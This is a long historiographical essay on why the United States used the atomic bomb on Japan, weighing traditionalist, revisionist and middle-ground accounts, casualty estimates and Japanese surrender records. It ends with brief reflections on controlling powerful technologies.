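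Stimson was replying to critics. Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* recounts that during 1946 Albert Einstein deplored the bombing on the front page of the New York Times, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed a wartime report by scientists who had opposed it. James Conant, president of Harvard and an adviser to the Manhattan Project, urged Stimson to respond, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. Truman separately told Stimson to "straighten out the record".

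Stimson was ambivalent about the assignment and had a lot of help with it. According to an account in Mother Jones, McGeorge Bundy, who was also working with him on his memoirs, collected rough drafts from four people. One was Bundy's father, Harvey, who argued that the main aim had been to save lives. Another was General Groves of the Manhattan Project, who described thoughtful men taking great care over a wise decision and gave himself much of the credit. Groves also claimed that the target was always going to be a "primarily military" city. He knew this was false, because his own preferred target had been Kyoto, an old capital with over a million people. When American Heritage reprinted the article in September 2026, its editors described it as "attributed to" Stimson.

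Bundy, who put the article together, admitted in a 1988 book that Stimson had overstated how far the government considered other options. In *Four Days in May* (2009), Sean Malloy adds that it was only after the war that Stimson and other defenders of the bombing described a stark choice between the bomb and a costly invasion. In February 1945 Stimson admitted that he had never studied the Pacific war as he had the war in Europe.

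Stimson's best evidence of careful thought was the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists he had set up in May 1945 to advise on atomic policy. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the committee and soon his Secretary of State, took the recommendation to him that day. Byrnes later recalled that Truman agreed reluctantly, because he could think of no alternative.

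But the committee's main task was to plan for atomic energy after the war. Its members discussed how to use the bomb but said little about whether to use it. Over lunch on May 31, they discussed a harmless demonstration. Two weeks later, a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, was the only committee member to change his mind, and he asked that Japan receive some warning.

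Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected more strongly. In June a committee under James Franck wrote the report that the Bulletin later printed, which proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. In July Leo Szilard organised a petition. Seventy scientists signed the final version, which urged Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, which meant Groves's organisation, and it did not reach Stimson's office until August 1. Truman was still in Germany and almost certainly never saw it, so the petition is poor evidence that he considered restraint and rejected it. The delay is rather good evidence that Groves's organisation controlled what reached him. In his 1990 survey of the literature, J. Samuel Walker finds that the scientists' concerns had no discernible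 effect on policy.

Writers who accepted Stimson's account still disagreed about who had decided. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* took his article to mean that he, more than any other man, was responsible for the bombing, although Stimson had claimed ultimate responsibility only for the recommendation. The final decision was Truman's "and his alone", according to the U.S. Army's official history.

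### Alperovitz and the Soviet motive

In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the main statement of the revisionist reading, Gar Alperovitz argued largely from timing. In April 1945 Truman was condemning Soviet conduct in Poland. After he learned about the bomb, in Alperovitz's account, he switched to a "strategy of a delayed showdown", putting off the quarrel and the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill until scientists had tested the weapon. The test came on July 16, the day before the conference opened. A working bomb would strengthen Truman's position over Eastern Europe, and it might end the war before Soviet troops could take Manchuria. Alperovitz argued that these aims explain why Truman did not soften the surrender terms, follow up Japanese peace moves, or wait for the Soviet Union to declare war.

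Scholars who agreed on little else attacked Alperovitz's book. Gabriel Kolko, a historian of the New Left, didn't think the bomb had caused much of the quarrel with the Soviets. Thomas Hammond found it "almost incredible" that the United States had not exploited its atomic monopoly more. Robert Maddox, the harshest critic, checked the book's footnotes and in 1973 called it a piece of "creative writing". He found it disconcerting that anyone treated it as a contribution to history.

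Bad footnotes would discredit particular claims, especially the elaborate plan of delay, which other historians also failed to find in the documents. But there is plenty of other evidence that American leaders considered the Soviet Union when they thought about the bomb. Groves's long report on the test, which is among the papers Alex Wellerstein has published to accompany his 2025 book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, reached Potsdam on July 21. Truman told Stimson that it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence", and Churchill thought Truman "a changed man" who now stood up to the Russians. Szilard remembered Byrnes saying that May that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe, though this is only Szilard's memory of a conversation that had dismayed him.

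All of this shows that American leaders expected the bomb to help them with Stalin. Alperovitz needs the stronger claim that Truman would have tried another way of ending the war if there had been no Soviet Union to impress. In a revised edition in 1985, he gave some support for this claim, arguing that several advisers had told Truman the bomb wasn't needed. But Barton Bernstein has disputed whether one of them, General Eisenhower, ever objected. Alperovitz changed very little else, though he said he would now put more stress on Byrnes.

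Walker concluded in 1990 that no scholar of the subject accepted Alperovitz's thesis in its pure form. But Alperovitz changed the questions historians asked. Before 1965, few of them took seriously the idea that diplomacy played a vital part in the decision.

### Plans that nobody questioned

Two historians who published in 1975 doubted that a special motive was needed to explain the bomb's use. In *A World Destroyed*, Martin Sherwin found that senior officials under Roosevelt had put off deciding how to use the bomb but had never seriously questioned whether they would use it if it worked. Truman inherited that assumption. Sherwin thought that ending the war was the main motive and diplomatic leverage was secondary. He regretted that the government had not seriously weighed the alternatives.

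Bernstein reached similar conclusions by going through the alternatives one at a time. Truman could have waited for the Soviets to attack Japan, exploded a bomb over an uninhabited area as a warning, softened the demand for unconditional surrender, explored the Japanese peace feelers, or relied on conventional weapons. Officials saw each option as less attractive or riskier than using the bomb. They also hoped the bomb would win concessions from the Soviets, but Bernstein considered this "a bonus". On this account, the United States would have used the bomb even without a Soviet motive, which Alperovitz has to deny.

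Documents from before the bombing support part of this. In his memorandum of April 23, 1945, which he used to brief Truman, Groves predicted that the bomb would help win the war more quickly and save American lives. So officials didn't invent that motive in 1947, even if they later exaggerated the number of lives. Alperovitz replied that Sherwin and Bernstein had given Roosevelt's legacy too much weight, because Japan's situation was changing so fast by the summer of 1945 that Truman had every opportunity to revise that legacy. Sherwin later moved some way towards Alperovitz's view, writing in 1981 that Truman had refused to modify the surrender terms partly because he "preferred to use the atomic bomb" to strengthen America's diplomatic position.

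Boaz Barak took his lesson about inevitability from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. Rhodes thought that once the weapon worked, "men discovered reasons to use it". If he was right, the reasons officials gave at the time are a poor guide to why the United States used it.

Leon Sigal's *Fighting to a Finish* (1988) attributed the momentum toward using the bomb to organisations pursuing their own interests, and criticised other historians for treating the bombing as a rational choice in the national interest. Groves wanted to justify the effort and expense of the Manhattan Project, so he avoided giving Truman alternatives that might upset his own plans. Groves and other military commanders made the key decisions about targets and timing. Truman was new to the job and badly informed. In practice, he could only stop the operation, and he had no compelling reason to do so.

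Walker found this useful but incomplete. Sigal showed how subordinates came to run the operation, but he didn't explain why Truman and his senior advisers let them, when they could have overruled any general. Walker also thought more work was needed on why Truman and his advisers reacted to the test of the plutonium bomb as if everything had depended on it. Groves had told Truman in April that the project's other type of bomb, which used uranium, would be ready around August 1 without needing a test. Walker suspected that Truman and his advisers had grasped or remembered little of this.

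### Truman's diary and letters

The diary notes and letters that led historians to reopen the question in the early 1980s are the best evidence of what Truman was thinking in the weeks before Hiroshima, but they resolved very little of the dispute.

On July 17, after Stalin had promised to enter the war against Japan on August 15, Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." Revisionists could take this as proof that he knew he could win without the bomb. The next day he told his wife that he had got what he came for, and added, "I'll say that we'll end the war a year sooner now". He seems to have wanted Soviet help and thought the war might otherwise last another year, which fits the traditionalist view. But he wrote in his diary the same day, "Believe Japs will fold before Russia comes in", and said he was sure they would when the bomb appeared over their homeland.

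A change of mind explains only some of the conflict. Walker points out that once Truman and his advisers had the details of the test, they decided they neither needed nor wanted the Soviets in the war. But those details arrived on July 21, three days after Truman wrote both the letter and the diary entry. Secrecy may explain the rest. Truman could not mention the bomb in a letter home, so he may have given Stalin the credit for an early peace to explain his good mood. If so, the two passages are compatible, but the letter is nearly useless as evidence that he expected a long war.

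Robert Messer, one of the first historians to work through the new documents, thought they made the question more open. Until 1980, historians had to infer Truman's views from other people's records and his own later accounts. Now both sides could quote notes he had written in the same week. Truman wrote down what was on his mind at the end of the day, when he was tired, and had no reason to make one day's notes agree with the next.

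### What did Truman know?

The most original recent account is based on another entry in the same diary, which historians had been quoting since 1980. On July 25 Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children, and that they had agreed on "a purely military" target. Hiroshima had several hundred thousand people and an army headquarters, but Peter Kuznick notes that American planners aimed at the civilian part of the city, and the bomb killed relatively few soldiers.

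Bernstein took the entry as a sign of self-delusion. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein proposes that Truman simply believed what he wrote. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, Wellerstein considers it more likely than not that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base and learned that it was a city only on August 8, two days after the attack. He also considers it more likely than not that Truman did not know a second bomb would be ready within days of the first, and that he had no forewarning of Nagasaki.

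The argument starts with Kyoto, which the officers and scientists choosing targets had put at the top of their list by May 1945. They chose it partly because it was large and still undamaged, and partly because they thought its educated inhabitants would understand what the weapon was. Stimson told Groves at the end of May that he would not allow Kyoto to be bombed. Groves kept trying to get the city back on the list, so Stimson raised the matter with Truman, for the last time on July 24 at Potsdam. Stimson gave a strategic reason in his diary, writing that destroying Kyoto might embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Soviet Union after the war. He recorded that Truman agreed with the utmost emphasis.

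Truman wrote his entry about soldiers and sailors the next day. In it he also ruled out dropping the bomb on "the old Capitol or the new", meaning Kyoto and Tokyo, and said he and Stimson were in accord. Wellerstein reads the entry as Truman's recollection of the Kyoto conversation. In his view, Stimson was anxious to save the city and exaggerated the contrast between it and the other targets, so Truman came away thinking he had chosen a base over a city. Wellerstein told Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics in 2026 that it made more sense to him to read the entry as an accurate record of what Truman thought they had agreed than to suppose Truman was misleading anyone in his own journal.

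He then went through every other documented contact between Truman and the planners, without assuming that they had also had unrecorded conversations. He found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the final attack order, which Stimson and General George Marshall approved. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, adds that Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement officials gave Truman named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

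The claim about the second bomb rests on a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on July 24. It gave dates of about August 6 for the first bomb "of tested type", meaning the plutonium bomb, and about August 24 for the next. The schedule didn't include the uranium bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima, so a reader who had forgotten that there were two designs would have expected one attack and then a gap of more than two weeks. This misreading would also largely solve Walker's puzzle about the test.

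Truman's actions after Nagasaki also fit this account. On August 10 Groves told Marshall in a memo that another bomb would be ready to use within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and didn't like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein regards the order to stop as Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb.

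The idea that Truman never really made the original decision is older than Wellerstein's book and better supported. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", although he had helped Stimson tell a grander story in 1947, and both versions suited him. A discussion of the documents on the history website Not Even Past likewise concludes that the most anyone can say with certainty is that Truman did not stop a process already under way when he took office. Wellerstein's new claim is that Truman misunderstood that process.

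Several pieces of evidence count against the view that Truman thought the target was a military base, though none is decisive. In April Stimson had given him a three-page memo describing a weapon so terrible that one bomb could destroy a whole city, but Truman could have known this and still supposed that his generals meant to drop it on a base. Groves's 23-page memo was harder to read, and Truman, who complained during the 45-minute meeting that he didn't like to read papers, may not have taken much of it in. Byrnes's report to Truman of the Interim Committee's recommendation is harder to reconcile with this view, because the recommendation mentioned workers' houses, but nobody recorded whether Byrnes mentioned them too.

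In his radio address on the evening of August 9, Truman called Hiroshima "a military base" and said it was chosen to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. By Wellerstein's own chronology, Truman had known the truth about Hiroshima for a day. Other people wrote most of Truman's public statements, so the address may show only what his staff had drafted, but it is hard to treat it as an innocent mistake.

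In a draft speech that December, Truman described the use of the bomb as "wholesale slaughter" and said that he and Stimson had weighed the decision "most prayerfully". Wellerstein treats the first remark as a sign of Truman's horror and rejects the second as a misrepresentation. That is defensible, since in December Truman could report his current feelings more reliably than his reasoning in July, but a traditionalist could accept the second remark and discount the first.

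The biggest difficulty is how much depends on what the documents leave out. Wellerstein is right that historians have often filled gaps in the record with whatever made sense in hindsight. But Truman and Stimson could have talked without taking notes, so the lack of a recorded warning doesn't prove that nobody gave one. The evidence makes it likely that Truman had a vague and overly comfortable idea of the target, but it gives less support to the claim that he thought Hiroshima was a military base with no city attached.

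Reviewers have mostly accepted the argument about 1945. Eric Ross, a historian of the atomic scientists, calls it the most original and provocative part of the book and finds it rigorously argued. His main reservation is that Wellerstein asserts Truman's influence on later presidents without tracing it through their administrations. In his review, *The Burden of the Bomb*, John Lauder, a former CIA officer and arms control negotiator, finds a "strong case" that Truman thought he was sparing civilians. His main complaint is that Wellerstein left out a well-known article on the hydrogen bomb. Neither reviewer tests the inference from the diary against the opposing evidence.

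The Truman Library Institute, which gave Wellerstein's book its 2026 award, said in its announcement that Truman had a role in the decision, though not the central one. According to Wellerstein's own website, Truman took no part in it. Two reviews still present the older view that Truman made the decision. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer introduces Wellerstein's book by saying that Truman would decide "if, when, and where" to use the weapon. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (2026), a review of another new history, David Vaiani writes that Truman "took the fateful decision".

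### Lessons for controlling a powerful technology

If Stimson's account is right, the system worked roughly as it should. An elected leader heard from his advisers and made a terrible choice between bad options. Anyone who wanted a better decision would try to improve the advice, perhaps by giving a body like the Interim Committee more time and asking it whether to use the weapon as well as how.

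If Alperovitz is right, better advice would have done little good, because Truman and Byrnes already understood the alternatives and avoided them to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. In that case, the danger lies in letting a few people control a decisive technology in secret. Restraint would have to come from those they couldn't overrule, such as a legislature, allies or an international authority.

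The historians who think that nobody really chose point to different faults. In Sherwin's and Bernstein's accounts, officials carried an assumption from the race against Germany into the war with Japan, which they didn't think was close to building a bomb. A review on the day Germany surrendered might have caught that. Sigal's account suggests that a leader needs advisers who don't work for the project, since its managers will not volunteer reasons to stop. Wellerstein's suggests that somebody has to check that the leader has understood the plan. Telling Truman plainly how many civilians lived in Hiroshima might have been enough.

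These failures can happen without anyone behaving badly. In *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, John Horgan quotes Wellerstein describing the bombings as the result of "an accumulation of smaller decisions" and a general assumption that the weapons would be used. Lauder connects this to the article he says Wellerstein missed, Warner Schilling's study of the hydrogen bomb, subtitled "How to Decide without Actually Choosing". Schilling argued that presidents make the smallest decision available to keep their options open. Those options may close anyway, because the programme continues in the meantime.

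Truman's order of August 10 was one remedy, because it barred commanders from dropping another atomic bomb without his approval. The original order had told them to drop further bombs as they became ready, so attacks would continue unless Truman stopped them. AI strategists who want a head of government to authorise each dangerous step in person are proposing much the same rule. It is a good safeguard if subordinates in 1945 acted without the knowledge of a president who would have been horrified by what they were doing. But if Truman wanted the bomb dropped to frighten Stalin, the rule gives the decision to the person who most needs to be restrained.

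## Was the bomb necessary to end the war with Japan?

Truman's motives don't settle whether the bomb was needed. He could have used it for good reasons even if Japan was about to surrender anyway. Historians have also meant different things by "necessary", and some of their arguments come from mixing these up.

Historians agree that Japan would have lost the war even if the United States had not used the bomb. By the summer of 1945 Japan had almost no navy or air force left, and an American blockade was cutting off its supplies. Historians disagree about when it would have surrendered and on what terms. The most important date in this dispute is November 1, 1945, when American troops were due to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands.

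| Was the bomb necessary to end the war... | Traditionalist reading | Revisionist reading | Middle-ground reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| at all? | No | No | No |
| before the November invasion? | Yes | No | Probably not |
| as early as August 15? | Yes | No, and waiting for the bomb may have prolonged the war | Yes |
| on terms the United States would accept? | Yes | No, if it had promised to keep the emperor | Japan needed some further shock, though perhaps not this one |

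Herbert Feis doesn't fit neatly into the table because he defended the bombing but thought Japan would soon have surrendered without it. He took his forecast from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of what bombing had achieved. Its 1946 summary concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945, and by the end of that year at the latest, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Revisionists relied on the same conclusion.

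Barton Bernstein later checked the Survey's evidence and found that it didn't support this conclusion. The historians Tsuyoshi Hasegawa and Richard Frank disagree about much of what follows, but both accept his critique. So for decades, writers on opposite sides of the argument about motives had relied on the same weak forecast.

### The alternatives

The scientists who opposed bombing a city wanted a harmless demonstration first. In 1985 Kai Erikson asked why the United States had not dropped the bomb on a thinly populated part of Japan, since it could still have attacked cities if the demonstration failed. McGeorge Bundy suggested that neutral observers at the New Mexico test might have carried a convincing warning to Tokyo. But the day after Hiroshima, the Japanese army told the cabinet that it was not sure the bomb was atomic and wanted to wait for its investigators. If the loss of a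 city did not convince the army, a harmless demonstration probably wouldn't have either.

The alternative to the bomb that revisionists favour most is softer surrender terms. On July 26 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Proclamation, which demanded unconditional surrender without promising that Japan could keep its emperor. Two weeks earlier the Japanese foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, had cabled his ambassador in Moscow that Japan would have to fight on as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. American codebreakers read the cable, and Truman knew about it.

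In *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, Frank points to a later exchange that revisionists seldom quote. Ambassador Naotake Sato advised Togo to accept unconditional surrender as long as the imperial house survived. Togo rejected this on July 21, and the codebreakers reported the exchange to American officials the next day. Togo was among the members of the government most willing to make peace, so a promise to preserve the throne would probably not have been enough to bring surrender in July.

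In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Hasegawa (2007) accepts that such a promise would not have guaranteed a quick surrender. The army had three further conditions: no occupation, Japanese control of disarmament, and Japanese trials for accused war criminals. He thinks the promise would still have strengthened the officials who wanted peace. Frank thinks it might have done the opposite, because the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, took the Proclamation as a sign that the Americans were tiring. "If we hold firm, they will yield before we do," Suzuki told his advisers.

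Hasegawa also suggests that the war might have ended sooner, possibly without the bombs, if Truman had made this promise and persuaded Stalin to sign the Proclamation. Frank's reply is hard to answer because it draws on Hasegawa's own research, which shows that Stalin wanted the war to last until Soviet troops had taken the territory his allies had promised him.

Japan's peace feelers were less promising than they sound. Japanese officials in Switzerland made approaches that nobody in Tokyo had authorised. The government asked the Soviet Union to mediate, but Japan's leaders couldn't agree on any terms to offer. Akira Iriye blames them for not approaching the Americans directly. Leon Sigal argues that the army would have blocked any direct approach, so for the diplomats it was "Moscow or nowhere".

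American intelligence was sceptical too. On July 13 General John Weckerling considered three explanations for Japan's approach to Moscow. He thought it unlikely that the emperor had overruled the military, possible that a peace faction had won, and most likely that Japan was trying to exploit American war-weariness. Frank now considers Weckerling's assessment too pessimistic about the emperor, but an official who read it in July had little reason to expect a surrender.

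Continued blockade and bombing might have ended the war without the atomic bomb. On August 11 the American air force received orders to attack Japan's railways instead of burning its cities. Frank thinks this would have caused famine in the crowded areas of Honshu, the largest island, and that fear of an uprising would have pushed the emperor to end the war. But about ten million Japanese were already close to starvation, and many of them would have died first.

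The remaining alternative to the bomb was Soviet entry into the war, which Stalin had already promised. In June 1945, American planners thought Japan would surrender only if it faced both a Soviet attack and either an invasion or the imminent threat of one.

Bernstein argued that none of these alternatives alone would probably have forced a surrender as quickly as the bomb did. He seems to have become more confident over time that a combination could have ended the war. In 1990 J. Samuel Walker reported him as saying that even several alternatives together might not have ended it by November 1. In his next survey, in 2005, Walker quoted Bernstein as judging it "very likely, though certainly not definite" that a combination would have ended the war by then.

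Hasegawa and Frank have each estimated what would have happened if one or both of the shocks had been missing.

| Scenario | Hasegawa | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the bombs nor Soviet entry | Gives no date, but rejects the Survey's forecast | Surrender between the end of August and the end of October |
| Both bombs, but no Soviet entry | Japan probably fights on | Surrender by the end of August or very early September |
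| Soviet entry, but no bombs | Surrender almost certainly before November 1 | Surrender between early September and early October |

These are guesses, and Frank's are more precise than the evidence allows. Still, all his dates fall before November 1, even though he is one of the revisionists' strongest critics. He also thinks the invasion would not have gone ahead on that date, because intercepted messages showed so many Japanese troops arriving on Kyushu that the American navy would have pressed hard to cancel it. So neither man gives much support to the claim that the bomb prevented a November invasion.

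Even a few more weeks of war could have killed a great many people. Frank complains that most writers ignore the civilians who were dying every day under Japanese occupation elsewhere in Asia. A longer war might also have let Soviet troops take all of Korea and part of northern Japan. Frank cites a report that 179,000 Japanese civilians died in Soviet-held Manchuria in the first winter after the war. These deaths bear on whether the bombing was justified, but they don't make it more likely that only the bomb could have brought a surrender.

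### The casualty estimates

In his 1955 memoirs, Truman wrote that an invasion might have killed half a million Americans. *Hiroshima at 60*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of Walker's 2005 survey, gives Truman's figure as dead and wounded combined. The difference is large because American planners expected about four men wounded for each one killed.

Rufus Miles challenged the estimate of half a million American deaths in 1985. He found that no military estimate from before the surrender put American deaths above 20,000. A year later Bernstein used newly opened records to raise the worst case to 46,000, a figure from a June 1945 planning paper that covered landings in two parts of Kyushu and then near Tokyo. He concluded that the half million was a post-war myth.

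The military historian D. M. Giangreco replied in 1997 that army planners had been working with much larger numbers. A staff paper from August 1944 estimated, based on the losses on Saipan, where about one American had died for every seven Japanese, that half a million Americans might die conquering Japan. Giangreco later drew attention to a memo in which the former president Herbert Hoover told Truman in the spring of 1945 that making peace could save between 500,000 and a million American lives. Truman passed the memo to several senior advisers.

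So the half-million figure existed before the war ended. But the army's staff called Hoover's figure much too high, and the estimates prepared for Truman's main meeting on the invasion, on June 18, were far lower. In a 2016 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Walker said there was no evidence that anyone told Truman an invasion would take hundreds of thousands of lives. Hoover's memo shows that this claim is too broad, though it may be true that none of Truman's military advisers told him so.

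Frank objects in *Downfall* (1999) that the June estimates were out of date by August. At the June 18 meeting, General Marshall expected about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu. By early August, intercepted messages pointed to well over half a million. This build-up is a good reason to distrust the low figures, but it doesn't justify the high ones, because if Frank is right that it would have kept the landing from going ahead, nobody would have died in it.

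Walker now thinks the argument over casualty numbers has mattered too much. In July 1945, with no major battle under way, about 775 American soldiers and Marines died in combat and another 2,300 or 2,400 died from wounds, disease, accidents and other causes. At that rate, nearly 8,000 more would have died if the war had continued from August 15 to November 1, although some would have died of illness or in accidents even in peacetime. The figure excludes sailors, about 880 of whom died in a single Japanese submarine attack that July. Walker thinks Truman would have used the bomb to save far fewer than 8,000 lives.

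### Nine days in August

Japan's leaders received three shocks in just over three days.

- August 6: An atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima.
- August 7: The cabinet discusses the attack, and the army asks to wait for its investigators. Togo cables Moscow to press for an answer about mediation.
- August 8: The emperor, Hirohito, tells Togo that the war must end soon. That evening a Japanese physicist's report on the bomb reaches Suzuki, who orders a meeting of the Supreme War Council, the six men who direct the war.
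- August 9: At about 4 a.m. the government learns of the Soviet attack. The council meets that morning, and news of Nagasaki arrives during the discussion. The members can't agree on whether to ask for one condition or four.
- August 10: In the early hours Hirohito supports accepting the Potsdam terms on the single condition that he keeps his position.
- August 14: The American reply is vague about his future, so the argument starts again and Hirohito intervenes a second time. That night some officers attempt a coup.
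- August 15: Hirohito announces the surrender on the radio.

The effect of the bomb is very hard to separate from that of the Soviet attack, because Japanese leaders had their own scientist's report on the bomb for only one night before they learned of the attack. Nobody can know what they would have done if the attack had come a week later.

The surviving records are of limited help. Japanese officials destroyed many documents before the occupation forces arrived, and much of the remaining evidence is post-war testimony from people with reputations to protect. The emperor's closest adviser, Koichi Kido, had strong reason to describe a ruler so moved by Hiroshima that he put his people before himself. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, privately called the bombs and the Soviet attack a godsend. He had wanted peace because he feared unrest at home, and they allowed the government to surrender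 without admitting that fear.

### What the Japanese records show

Sadao Asada, a historian at Doshisha University, made the main case for the bomb in a 1998 article. He argued that the bomb was a greater shock than the Soviet attack because it came as a surprise and struck Japan itself, whereas the army had long expected the Soviet attack, which took place in Manchuria. In his account, on August 7 Togo proposed considering the Potsdam terms, and both Hirohito and Suzuki had decided to end the war before they heard about the Soviet attack.

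Hasegawa went through this evidence item by item. The claim about Togo comes from a cabinet secretary's post-war testimony, and Togo's memoirs don't mention any such proposal. His cable to Moscow that day suggests he still hoped for Soviet mediation. Asada also quoted Hirohito as telling Togo on August 8 not to miss the chance of "bargaining for more favorable conditions". Asada added the words "with the Allied powers" in brackets, which makes Hirohito sound ready to deal with the Americans. But Japan was bargaining only with Moscow at the time, and the bracketed words do not appear in the Japanese version of Asada's article.

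Hasegawa's argument from timing is weaker. He points out that the Supreme War Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima but met within hours of the Soviet attack. However, by the account he finds more reliable, Suzuki had called a meeting as soon as he received the physicist's report on August 8. Some of the delay after Hiroshima came from waiting to find out what the weapon was, and the Soviet attack required no such wait.

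The army's reaction is open to both interpretations. Its deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, wrote in his diary on August 7 that the news from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. On August 9 he wrote, "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that he had misjudged the situation. Hasegawa reasonably concludes that the Soviet attack was the bigger shock to him. Frank replies that the attack didn't make Kawabe want to surrender, since he proposed martial law and a military government that same day to continue the war. When American interrogators asked Kawabe in 1949 which event had mattered more, he said he couldn't give a definite answer.

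Hirohito's statements varied with his audience. In his broadcast to the public on August 15, he spoke of a cruel new bomb and did not mention the Soviet Union. In a message to the armed forces two days later, he gave the Soviet attack as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. Frank explains the difference by saying that commanders in China and Southeast Asia were refusing to surrender, and that the Soviet threat was more likely to persuade them. Frank also cites a private letter in which Hirohito told his son that Japan had neglected science. But Hirohito wrote the letter after the surrender, and it explains why Japan lost the war better than it explains why Japan surrendered when it did.

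By Frank's count, Hasegawa's evidence includes twelve statements by Japanese leaders about what ended the war. Two give the bomb as the main cause, three give the Soviet attack, and seven mention both.

Frank's own solution is to treat the surrender as two steps. Somebody with authority had to decide to surrender, and then several million armed men had to obey. He thinks the bomb did more to persuade Hirohito, while the Soviet attack did more to persuade the commanders overseas. This explains more of the evidence than a simple ranking does. It also led Frank to change his mind after reading Hasegawa's book and conclude that Hirohito's intervention had done more than the bombs to break the generals' will to fight.

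The two also disagree about Nagasaki. Hasegawa thinks the second bomb made no difference, since the council continued the same argument after hearing about it. Frank notes that on the morning of the bombing, the army minister, Korechika Anami, said Japan shouldn't assume more atomic bombs were coming. By the afternoon he was warning that the Americans might have over a hundred. Nagasaki seems to have changed his view of the weapon, though he still wanted to fight.

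Ward Wilson's *The Winning Weapon?* (2007) goes further than Hasegawa. Wilson argues that Japan had two plans for avoiding unconditional surrender, which were to get better terms through Moscow and to inflict so many casualties on an American landing force that Washington would negotiate. In his view, both plans could still have succeeded after Hiroshima, but neither could after the Soviet attack.

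Wilson is clearly right about the diplomatic plan, but his argument about the military plan is more doubtful. The army's chief of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu, told Hirohito on August 10 that the Soviet attack was unfavourable but didn't rule out a decisive battle against the Americans. The Soviet Union had too few ships to land a large force near Tokyo, though Frank accepts that it might have taken Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. The bombs may have been the greater threat to the military plan, because the United States might not need to invade if it could destroy Japan's cities from the air.

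When a reader of his blog recommended Wilson's argument, Wellerstein replied that he still did not see how anyone could separate the effect of the bombs from that of the Soviet attack. That seems right for the surrender on August 15. Whether Japan would have surrendered before November is easier to judge, at least if Frank's dates are roughly correct. Without the bombs, or without the Soviet attack, Japan would still have surrendered by then, and only the timing would have changed. Hasegawa would agree about the bombs, but not about the Soviet attack.

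### How Walker's account of the consensus changed

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), the bombing caused no significant controversy in the United States for roughly two decades. It had critics from the start, but most Americans accepted the official account. By 1990, experts had moved far from that account. Walker reported a consensus that year that the bomb "was not needed to avoid an invasion" or to end the war within a fairly short time. He thought it was much harder to say whether the bomb had shortened the war at all.

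Revisionists made good use of this during the dispute over the Smithsonian's planned exhibition of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American nuclear safety agency, and he recalls scholars saying that even this conservative government historian agreed with them. He thought they were quoting him out of context, and was annoyed enough to write a book on the subject.

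In his 2005 survey he kept part of the earlier conclusion. He still thought that the bomb was "probably not necessary" to end the war before the planned invasion, because Soviet entry, bombing, hunger and falling morale could well have persuaded Hirohito to surrender in the remaining twelve weeks, and that traditionalists accepted high casualty estimates too easily.

In 1990 Walker left open whether the bomb had been necessary to end the war at the earliest possible moment, but he later concluded that it had been. He also accepted that Japan had not decided to surrender before Hiroshima, which he thought Frank had shown "beyond reasonable doubt". Frank had used American records along with Japanese material that became available after Hirohito died in 1989, and Asada had reached the same conclusion from Japanese wartime sources. Bernstein's articles of the 1990s also moved Walker toward this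 position.

A strategist who quotes only the 1990 survey will therefore make the bomb look less important than Walker later thought it was. Someone who has heard only that historians now reject revisionism may make the opposite mistake and assume that they again accept Stimson's view that the choice was between the bomb and an invasion, which Walker also rejects.

Historians also agree less than the new consensus suggests. Walker's *Recent Literature on Truman's Atomic Bomb Decision* (2014) describes scholars as moving away, "perhaps decisively", from the extremes, and its subtitle presents the triumph of the middle ground as a question. Hasegawa and Frank are both near this middle ground, yet they disagree about whether the bombs would have worked without the Soviet attack. In an exchange with Hasegawa, Asada dismissed even the central idea of Hasegawa's book, a race between Truman and Stalin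 to finish the war, arguing that any such race lasted only two weeks.

Historians had not settled the question by the eightieth anniversary in 2025. In *Rain of Ruin* (2025), Richard Overy considers the atomic bombs together with the firebombing of Japanese cities and attributes the surrender to several pressures, including the Soviet attack and the fear of unrest at home. Wellerstein's book of the same year is mainly about what Truman understood. It gives historians a new reason to doubt that Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion, but it bears much less on what persuaded Hirohito to surrender.

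### Can a new weapon compel a rival?

If the traditionalists are right, the only country with a new weapon used it to force a determined enemy to surrender in nine days. This is the best historical evidence that a technological lead can be decisive by itself. But even in Frank's account, Japan was also blockaded, hungry and unable to hit back at American cities, and had an emperor who could overrule a divided government. He thinks the bombs would probably have forced a surrender without the Soviet attack, but he doesn't suggest they would have done so against an opponent that wasn't already weakened.

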